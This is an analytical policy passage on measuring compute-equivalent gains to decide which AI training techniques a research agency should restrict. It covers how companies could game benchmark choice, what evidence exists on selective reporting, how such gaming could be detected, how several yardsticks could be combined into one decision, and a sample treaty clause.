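An unreliable yardstick had fairly mild consequences under all these rules. If Anthropic overestimated a model's effective compute, it ran its tests a few weeks early. A research agency that made the same mistake would stop someone's work, and might drive it abroad or into secrecy. An estimate that ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× is good enough to justify a closer look, but it's a poor basis for a ban at 2×.

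A research agency would also find it harder to revise its yardstick. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and could rewrite a definition within weeks of finding a fault. Governments that distrust each other could not make changes that quickly, since any change would make some country's research legal and another's illegal. They would need to agree at the start on who may replace a benchmark and on what grounds, as the EU did, and to expect to replace their first choice.

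The wording on expectations is most worth copying. SB 1047 would have covered a model that "could reasonably be expected" to reach a given performance, and progress that Anthropic expects can be enough to meet its threshold. A research rule could likewise apply to a technique whose CEG is below the threshold in small tests but rises steadily with scale. To prevent the agency from using forecasts to ban any technique it likes, the rule should require it to publish its forecast and the measurements behind it, or at least share them with inspectors from every member state.

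## How the choice of yardstick can be gamed, and how that shows

Once a research rule exists, a company that wants to keep working on a technique will prefer a benchmark on which the technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is small, while a rival company or government will prefer one on which it is large. Reasoning training had CEGs from about 1 to about 100 depending on the benchmark, so each side could support its case with a genuine result.

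Developers normally want a new model to look as good as possible, so nearly all the evidence on gaming concerns inflated scores. But under a rule restricting AI research, they would benefit from a weak result. That is probably easier to produce, because careless settings are enough to make a good technique look poor.

### How each side can move the result

The simplest way to game the choice of yardstick is to run several tests and report only one. The developer cites the test with the smallest gain, and the accuser cites the one with the largest.

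Both the developer of a new technique and an accuser can exploit a saturated test. Suppose the baseline scores 95%, tenfold compute would add only one more point, and the new technique scores 95.5%. The developer can point out that the half-point gain is within the margin of error, while an accuser can put it into the formula and get a CEG of 10^(0.5/1), or about 3.2. A test so hard that both models score zero helps only the developer, because it shows no difference.

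A party can also hide most of what reasoning training adds by prompting for an immediate answer or setting a small thinking budget. It can shrink the CEG by tuning the baseline much more than the new technique, and an accuser can inflate the CEG by doing the opposite.

Even on a fixed test, each side can repeat the run and report the result that suits it. Suppose a technique truly adds 3 points on a benchmark where tenfold compute adds 10, so its CEG is 2. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest of ten runs will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average and the highest about 4.5. The developer could then report a CEG of 1.4 and the accuser 2.8.

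Steering research takes longer and doesn't require manipulating a test. Under a rule based on loss, a company could move its researchers to reinforcement learning, where the CEG on ordinary text is around 1 or below, and every technique it submitted would pass legitimately. It is debatable whether this counts as gaming, since the rule is supposed to move people out of restricted research, but the yardstick has failed if the new work is as dangerous as the old.

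### Evidence from AI evaluation

In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues measured how much the choice of tasks affects a ranking. They ranked 55 models by their average scores on different selections of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, which was then a standard test of language understanding. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three. Many of the models were variants of one design, so small differences could easily change the order. The result shows that the choice of tasks can determine which of several closely matched models ranks first, but not how much it changes the size of a gain.

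Developers now have many more benchmarks to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 public coding benchmarks in 39 model releases from six developers in the year to October 2026. Anyone who reports five of them can choose from 65,780 combinations. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked eleven recent model releases for the 56 benchmarks it studied and found that none reported more than two. Such a wide choice makes it hard to notice when developers pick favourable tests, though it doesn't prove that they do.

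Developers can also train models for a test without seeing its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models that, according to their developers, had received only general pre-training. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on the exam questions of MMLU and 19 points on the school mathematics of GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same sets of similar questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

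Even the format of a question could create a lead. On two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models did no better when the team took the most probable answer text as a model's choice, but they were well ahead when the team listed the four options and asked each model to pick one, as MMLU does.

The difference could be very large in CEG terms. If tenfold compute added 20 points on GSM8K (an assumed figure), a lead of 19 points would be a CEG of about 9, and a lead of half a point would be about 1.06. Which figure is fairer depends on the technique. Equal practice is a good correction when evaluators want to judge a network design or an optimiser. If the technique is a way of teaching mathematics, equal practice gives the baseline much of the same benefit and hides the gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think training for the test makes comparisons misleading, but they don't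 regard it as misconduct.

The best evidence on selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many unreleased models and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 such models before releasing Llama 4.

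Entering several copies of a model and keeping the best score can raise its result, because scores vary by chance. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The first gap must be due to chance, because the copies were identical. Chance could also account for much of the second, because each score had a margin of error of around 20 points or more.

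They also fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclose this. Others could easily repeat the experiment with identical copies.

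A cruder method is to use different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 team did this and that the results "were fudged a little bit."

Weak testing also happens without any motive to mislead. *Frontier Lag* (2026) examined academic papers that evaluate language models. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, about 9%, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older. An agency that receives a poor evaluation therefore shouldn't assume bad faith.

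### The American chip rule

A company has already designed a product around a threshold in US AI policy. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule (BIS 2022) covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800.

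A chip that missed either condition fell outside the controls. The next month, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an alternative to its A100 that transfers data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Nvidia said openly that the chip met the government's "clear test". An analyst told Lee that the slower connection was a clear downgrade for data centres that link thousands of chips, so the limit had some effect. Fortune (2023) reports that Nvidia also adjusted its newer H100 for the Chinese market.

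A year later, BIS changed the metric. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the original rule could provide "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The new rule dropped the transfer rate. It applied its strictest controls to data-centre chips with either a processing score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. BIS added performance density, which is the processing score relative to the chip's area, so that buyers couldn't get around the limit by combining many smaller chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and the H800, the adjusted version of the H100.

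Nvidia followed the law as written. The rule was precise, so the company knew exactly what to change, and it could apparently reduce the transfer rate without losing most of a chip's value for AI training. A developer could likewise give up some performance on a research yardstick and keep most of the gain elsewhere. The delay would matter more for research than it did for chips, because an export ban can stop further sales but nobody can recall a published technique.

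### Signs of gaming

Each kind of distortion leaves a sign that an agency can look for, although every sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Distortion | Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only a convenient metric | Other yardsticks give very different CEGs, beyond the usual spread for such techniques | The technique is narrow |
| Choosing a saturated or impossible test | The baseline scores no better with *k* times the compute, where *k* is the gain threshold | The test has aged, or small models can't do it |
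| Choosing settings that hide or inflate the gain | A small change in prompt, tuning or thinking time moves the CEG a lot | The technique needs particular settings |
| Training for the test | The gain shrinks on held-out questions, or after equal practice | The model has learned a real but narrow skill |
| Picking one run out of many | A repeat gives a much less extreme result | The first run was lucky or unlucky |
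| Steering research around the yardstick | Models improve faster than the submitted techniques can explain | Developers used more compute or better data |

To use the first sign, an agency has to know how much a technique's CEG usually varies between yardsticks. It could find out by testing a few familiar techniques of each type on all its yardsticks. If the CEGs of known optimisers rarely differ by more than 1.5× between tests, a new optimiser with a CEG of 1.1 on its developer's chosen test and 4 on another needs an explanation. A gap of that size would be normal for reasoning training.

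Comparing scores on public and held-out tests can expose inflated results. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than a model's developer did. Inspectors can also search the training data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search that checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Matching text alone can miss paraphrased questions, according to research cited in *BAITBENCH* (2026).

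A developer that hides a gain will often have a model that can score higher than the developer reported, so inspectors can rerun the test with more thinking time and better prompts. They can also read what the company tells its customers and investors. A company that reports a CEG of 1.2 to the agency but advertises a breakthrough to investors should have to explain the difference.

Steering is the hardest distortion to see in any single submission. Scher lists tests for unexplained capability gains as one way to monitor declared organisations. These tests could help detect steering if they cover abilities outside the official yardstick. An agency should also look at the distribution of results across submissions. If dozens of techniques have CEGs between 1.8 and 2 and almost none fall between 2 and 2.2, developers are probably adjusting their work or their measurements to stay below a 2×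 threshold.

### Defences and their costs

**Naming the yardstick before the work starts** stops both sides from picking a metric after they have seen the results. This could be part of the advance registration of research plans, another of Scher's proposals. But the developer then knows the target and can design around it, as Nvidia did. Researchers also can't always predict what a technique will improve. If someone registers a method to speed up translation and it turns out to help with programming, the agency needs the power to add a test.

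**Selection by the authority** takes the choice of benchmark away from the developer but doesn't make it neutral, because under a treaty the officials who choose would represent states with companies of their own to protect. Companies can also still design around the metric, as chipmakers did with the transfer rate that BIS chose for its export controls.

Consultation can reveal mistakes, and BIS drew on public comments when it revised the chip rule. But advance notice also gives people time to act before a rule takes effect. BIS refused to delay such rules by as much as six months because Chinese buyers could have used the time to stockpile equipment. Researchers who learned that a stricter yardstick was coming could similarly rush to publish. An agency could pause publication of the affected techniques while it consults, but this would also hold up harmless work.

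The authority should also limit the tuning on both sides of the comparison, as Dehghani and colleagues suggest.

**Secret or freshly written tests** protect best against training for the test, but the protection weakens with use because a developer who sees a score after each submission can learn something about the questions. Dehghani and colleagues cite a theoretical result in which the worst-case score inflation grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to questions. For the same number of submissions, four times as many questions would halve it. They also cite studies of image tests and machine-learning competitions that found much less inflation in practice.

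Test questions can leak more directly when the developer runs the model being tested. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that serve their models to Arena users from their own servers can collect every prompt sent to those models. An agency should therefore run secret tests on its own machines, which requires developers to hand over their models.

Secrecy also makes a ruling hard to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns of the risks when private organisations hide some or all of an evaluation. The problem is worse between rival states, because a government could leak the questions to its own companies or write questions that make a rival's technique look powerful. Each state could contribute a share of the questions, and the agency could leave out a state's own share when judging its companies. If results differed widely between the shares, that would at least signal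 a problem.

Alternatively, the agency could write new questions for each important case and publish them after the ruling so that outsiders could repeat the test. It would have to run its saved baseline models on every new set to get a new reference curve, which takes far less compute than retraining them. Writing good questions, however, takes experts and time, and the agency may not be able to publish questions that test for dangerous capabilities.

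Random draws from a large pool make it harder to prepare for a particular test, and rival states could watch the draw. But whether a technique is restricted then depends partly on luck. Suppose a pool has ten tests and a technique helps on two of them. A draw of three tests misses both 47% of the time, and a draw of six misses both 13% of the time. The same technique could be legal under one draw and restricted under the next. Drawing questions from every subject, instead of drawing whole subjects, would reduce this variation.

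Someone still has to choose which benchmarks go into the pool. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selects benchmarks that appear in the release reports of at least two of five developers. This excludes tests that only one developer reports, but if a research rule used the same method, the companies subject to the rule would decide what goes into the pool.

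Publishing all results addresses selective reporting most directly. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. A research agency could similarly require reports of every run of a technique, including failures, and base its ruling on the average.

Full publication has a drawback here that it doesn't have for an ordinary ranking, because every secret project would learn from a public table of CEGs which techniques are worth copying. The agency could instead give the complete results to inspectors from all member states and publish only the ruling, though each extra reader adds to the risk of leaks.

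This defence also depends on knowing which runs took place, and a small experiment is easy to hide. Scher suggests that companies keep records and disclose them on request, and that five or more employees in different divisions regularly state that no banned research is under way. Those statements could also confirm that the company has reported every test of a technique. To hide a bad result, the company would then need several people to lie, which is harder to arrange than leaving the result out of a report.

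## Combining yardsticks into one decision rule

Testing every technique on several yardsticks makes selective reporting harder, but it gives the agency several compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) for each technique, and the agency must reach a single verdict. It could restrict a technique if its gain reaches the threshold on any yardstick, or only if it does so on all of them. It could also compare the median or average gain with the threshold, or set a separate threshold for each yardstick.

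### Four techniques under five rules

The multiples in this example are illustrative, but each row follows a pattern found in real techniques. The optimiser helps a little on every yardstick. The data filter selects better training text, which improves test scores but not the prediction of ordinary text. The cyber dataset only teaches a model to exploit software flaws.

| Technique | Loss | Suite | Cyber test | Median | Geometric mean |
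|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| Data filter | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| Reasoning training | 1.0 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3.30 |
| Cyber dataset | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.82 |

With a threshold of 2×, the choice of rule decides the fate of every technique except the optimiser:

| Rule | Techniques it restricts |
|---|---|
| Any yardstick at 2× or more | Data filter, reasoning training, cyber dataset |
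| All yardsticks at 2× or more | None |
| Median at 2× or more | Reasoning training |
| Geometric mean at 2× or more | Reasoning training |
| Separate thresholds: 2× on loss, 3× on the suite, 2× on the cyber test | Reasoning training, cyber dataset |

Because one training run produces all of a model's abilities at once, each of the first three rules can be read as the compute the baseline recipe would need to match a technique. The any-rule uses the compute needed to match it on every yardstick, the median on most yardsticks, and the all-rule on at least one. For reasoning training, the baseline would need 9 times the compute under the any-rule, 4 times under the median, and no extra compute under the all-rule. The median does not depend on the size of the gain when a technique helps on only one yardstick, so it would permit the cyber dataset even if its CEG on the cyber test were 600.

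The rules also differ in how easily a developer can evade them. Under the all-rule, hiding the gain on one test is enough. The median is not much harder to evade. If a small thinking budget cut the suite result for reasoning training from 9 to 1, the median would fall from 4 to 1. Under the any-rule, the developer would have to hide the gain on the cyber test as well. An accuser who wants to inflate a result would find the any-rule easiest to exploit.

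Separate thresholds let drafters correct for differences between yardsticks. In the time the field takes to gain 2× on perplexity, it gains about 3.1× on Epoch AI's capability index. This is why the suite threshold in the example is 3× and why the data filter is not restricted. There is also a precedent for stricter limits in a dangerous field. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

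### Why multiples need a geometric mean

To take a geometric mean, evaluators multiply the *n* CEGs together and take the *n*th root. The arithmetic mean treats gains and losses unequally. Suppose a technique has a CEG of 4 on one yardstick and 0.25 on another. The arithmetic mean is about 2.1, which suggests that the technique is about twice as good as the baseline. But if evaluators measure the baseline against the technique instead, the CEGs are 0.25 and 4, so the baseline also looks about twice as good. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

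The arithmetic mean also gives too much weight to a single large figure. For the cyber dataset, it is 2.67, which is high enough to restrict the dataset, compared with a geometric mean of 1.82.

Computer engineers had the same argument in the 1980s about how to summarise a machine's speed. *How not to lie with statistics* (Fleming and Wallace, 1986) recommended the geometric mean for results expressed relative to a reference machine. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because what matters is total running time. In Smith's example, one computer runs two programs in 1 and 1,000 seconds, and another runs them in 10 and 100 seconds. The geometric mean is the same for both computers, although the second finishes both programs in about a ninth of the time.

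Smith's remedy was to add up the results before comparing them with the reference machine. An agency can do the same within a suite. Suppose a technique adds 3 points on each of two tests, and tenfold compute adds 10 points on one and 2 on the other. If evaluators convert each test separately, the CEGs are 2.0 and 31.6, with a geometric mean of 7.9. If they average the scores first, the technique adds 3 points and tenfold compute adds 6, so the CEG is 3.2. The second figure is more trustworthy because the test where scores rise less with compute has less influence on it. Ho and colleagues also combine results first, estimating one ability from all the benchmarks before converting it to compute.

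The remedy doesn't work across different kinds of yardstick, because a loss can't be added to an exam score. Compute multiples are the only common unit in that case, and the geometric mean is the best available average. But unlike the any-rule or the median, it doesn't correspond to the compute needed to achieve any particular result.

### Weights are a political choice

In a weighted geometric mean, evaluators raise each CEG to the power of its weight and multiply the results, with the weights adding up to 1. With equal weights, the cyber dataset falls below the 2× threshold, but it becomes restricted if the cyber test's weight rises from 33% to 39%. Reasoning training falls below the threshold if loss gets more than about 61% of the weight and the other two yardsticks share the rest equally. A government whose companies lead in reasoning training would therefore have a reason to argue that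 loss deserves more weight because it is objective.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that compare countries, calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Equal weights are also a judgement, and they may hide that nobody knows the right weights. One method in the handbook gives each expert a fixed number of points to divide among the indicators, and it works for up to about a dozen indicators, which would be enough here. But the OECD warns that methods based on consultation need an agreed policy, which international comparisons often lack. The parties to a treaty on AI research would probably also fail to agree on one.

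Near-duplicate tests can shift the weights here, as they can within a suite. If the agency adds a second cyber test that closely resembles the first, the cyber dataset's multiples become 1, 1, 6 and 6, and its geometric mean rises from 1.82 to 2.45. The rule now restricts the dataset, although the agency has learned almost nothing new. Adding a second general suite instead would lower the mean to 1.57. The OECD suggests giving correlated indicators less weight, but adds that they may still measure different things.

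A simple check is to leave out each yardstick in turn and see whether the verdict changes. The geometric mean for reasoning training stays at 2 or above whichever yardstick the agency drops, and the means for the optimiser and the data filter stay below 2. For the cyber dataset, dropping either the loss yardstick or the suite raises the mean to 2.45, so an agency shouldn't present that verdict as a technical finding.

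Any average also lets a low result offset a high one. The OECD advises against averaging when a gain on one goal cannot make up for a loss on another. This applies to the cyber dataset, because average results elsewhere do not make a model that has become much better at breaking into computers any safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, similarly warns that systems trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in some areas despite poor general scores. Separate thresholds therefore make more sense for particular harms than any weighted average.

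### False alarms and missed techniques

Using separate thresholds with the any-rule increases the risk of false alarms, because every extra test is another chance for a harmless technique to exceed a threshold by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 14% for three tests (1 − 0.95³) and 40% for ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Drug regulators face the same problem when a trial measures several outcomes and success on any one would count. The US FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) calculates that an error rate of 2.5% for one outcome rises to about 7% for three and 22% for ten. It notes that the increase may be smaller if the outcomes are correlated.

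Errors in AI tests are probably correlated, because all the scores come from the same trained model. If a training run goes well by chance, the model may do better on everything. If all the tests always erred together, ten tests would produce no more false alarms than one. The true false-alarm rate for ten positively correlated tests is therefore between 5% and 40%. An agency could estimate it by training the baseline several times and counting how often one copy appears to beat another. Asking the same model more questions wouldn't remove the shared error, but training it again from a different random start would reduce it.

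The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With three tests, each gets 1.7% instead of 5%. This makes the agency miss more real gains. Suppose tenfold compute adds 10 points on a test and the measured gain has a standard error of 1 point. To be 95% confident that the true CEG is at least 2, evaluators need a measured CEG of about 2.9, or about 3.3 with the correction.

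The all-rule errs in the opposite direction and can miss techniques that really exceed the threshold. The FDA gives the example of a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on each of two independent outcomes, which has only a 64% chance of detecting both. With a third such outcome the chance would fall to 51%, so at those odds the rule would miss a technique that exceeded the threshold on all three yardsticks about half the time.

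The right balance between the two errors depends on how much harm each one does. A false alarm stops harmless work, at least until a retest, while a missed technique may be published and then can't be withdrawn. Someone who supports a halt will accept many more false alarms than someone who wants a light restriction. Whichever balance the drafters choose, they should settle the list of tests and the correction before seeing any results, as the FDA asks of drug companies.

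### Testing in stages

Running every test on every technique is expensive as well as error-prone. An agency could instead start with a small, cheap loss test and release any technique that shows little gain. It would then run a broad suite of tests on the remaining techniques at the reference scale. Last, it would run dangerous-capability tests on techniques that might still pose a particular danger or whose suite results were too close to the threshold to decide.

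Writers on AI governance recommend a similar order for regulating models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, concludes that training compute, if regulators use it at all, may work best as an easy-to-apply initial filter, followed by other measures.

However, a loss screen fails badly on the four techniques above. A screen set at 1.5× would release all of them, including reasoning training, with its ninefold gain on the suite. Lowering the screen to 1.2× would send only the optimiser on for further testing, the one technique that no yardstick restricts. Loss barely reflects gains from post-training, and in this example the screen also misses the two changes to training data.

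The fix is a separate route that lets research on post-training or training data skip the loss screen and go straight to the suite. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly concludes that laws based on training compute are useful for pre-screening but not for governing what happens after training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes capability tests both as a second stage for models that exceed a compute threshold and as an alternative way for a model to come under the law, as in the European Union. A research rule needs both designs because loss can detect only some techniques.

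Even for the research that loss measures well, a screen makes the procedure a partial all-rule, because a technique must exceed two thresholds before the agency restricts it. If the screen catches 90% of the techniques that deserve restriction and the suite catches 90% of those, the agency catches 81% overall. The agency should therefore set the screen well below the main threshold. It could also send a random sample of released techniques to the suite and lower the screen if too many exceed 2×. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar role for capability tests in a pause on AI development, where compute would be the main trigger and the tests would help recalibrate it.

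### Matching the rule to its purpose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises policymakers to start with the threshold that fits a law's intent, then check how early they can measure it, how much agreement there is on the method, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Loss does best on all three. A dangerous-capability test often fits the intent best, but it comes late, has no standard method, and may have to stay secret.

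| Purpose of the research limit | Main yardstick | Other yardsticks | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress in general, or prevent a runaway | Broad suite | AI-research test; for a runaway, also the cost of running finished models | Restrict if either the suite or the AI-research test reaches its threshold |
| Keep a compute cap meaningful | Loss for optimisers and similar changes, the suite for everything else | Repeat tests at larger scales | One yardstick for each type of technique, with a low threshold because small gains accumulate |
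| Prevent particular harms | A dangerous-capability test for each harm | Broad suite, where small models score zero on the harm itself | Separate thresholds, with no averaging |

None of these purposes requires a weighted mean of all the yardsticks. Its main attraction is that it produces a compromise, which rival governments may need. But they can instead compromise on the thresholds, which are easier for outsiders to understand.

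### A model clause

This version suits drafters who want to slow general progress and are also worried about a few specific harms. The numbers are examples. The reference scale of 10²² FLOP matches the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft agreement.

1. **Test for restriction.** The Agency shall restrict a training technique if a model trained with it on 10²² FLOP scores higher than a model trained with the baseline recipe on 2 × 10²² FLOP, either on the general suite or on a dangerous-capability test that this clause requires. Both amounts include post-training.
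2. **Baseline.** The baseline recipe is the complete training method in Annex A, including its data and post-training. The Agency shall not add later techniques to it.
3. **Entry.** A technique that changes only the optimiser, normalisation or another component listed in Annex B shall first take a loss test at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, in bits per byte and with the baseline's training data. The Agency shall permit the technique if its CEG is below 1.5 at both scales and does not clearly rise between them. Every other technique shall go directly to the general suite.
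4. **General suite.** The suite gives equal weight to mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. Each model may use up to 16,000 tokens per task.
5. **Dangerous-capability tests.** A technique whose training data or practice tasks come from cybersecurity, biology or AI research shall also take the test for that field. If both models score no better than chance, the Agency shall use an easier test before it rules.
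6. **Uncertainty.** A score counts as higher or lower only with 95% confidence. If a result is uncertain, the Agency shall train each model three more times and use the average. If the suite result is still uncertain, the technique shall take all the dangerous-capability tests, and the Agency shall permit it unless one of them requires restriction.
7. **Combinations.** The Agency shall treat a combination of techniques as one technique.

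Under the first paragraph, the main threshold does not need a reference curve. To try the clause on the four techniques, suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points on both the suite and the cyber test, so that doubling the baseline's compute adds 3 points. Suppose also that each measured difference has a standard error of 1 point.

| Technique | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Loss test, CEG 1.4 | Permitted without further tests |
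| Data filter | Suite, 1.0 point above the doubled baseline | Uncertain after one run, restricted after four |
| Reasoning training | Suite, 6.5 points above the doubled baseline | Restricted after one run |
| Cyber dataset | Suite, 3.0 points below the doubled baseline; cyber test, 4.8 points above it | Restricted because of the cyber test |

The data filter shows why the clause needs a procedure for close results. After one run, the 90% interval for its CEG is 1.7 to 3.7. If nearly all the error comes from chance differences between training runs, four runs halve it, narrowing the interval to 2.1 to 3.0. Checking the results twice creates a second chance of a false alarm, so the real false alarm rate is somewhat above 5%.

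The verdicts match those of the any-rule, but the optimiser is never tested on the suite or the cyber test, and reasoning training is tested only on the suite. Drafters whose main aim is to protect a compute cap could add that a CEG of 2 on the loss test alone is enough for restriction. They would probably also want a lower threshold.

Annex B will attract most of the disputes, because a developer gains from describing a new technique as a change of optimiser. Mixture-of-experts designs and very deep networks should stay off the list, since loss can misjudge both. The paragraph on combinations is also hard to enforce. Three permitted techniques with CEGs of 1.3 each would reach about 2.2 if their gains multiply, and all three may be public by the time someone combines them. The agency could forbid the combination in monitored training runs, but it couldn't stop a secret project from using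 the combination.
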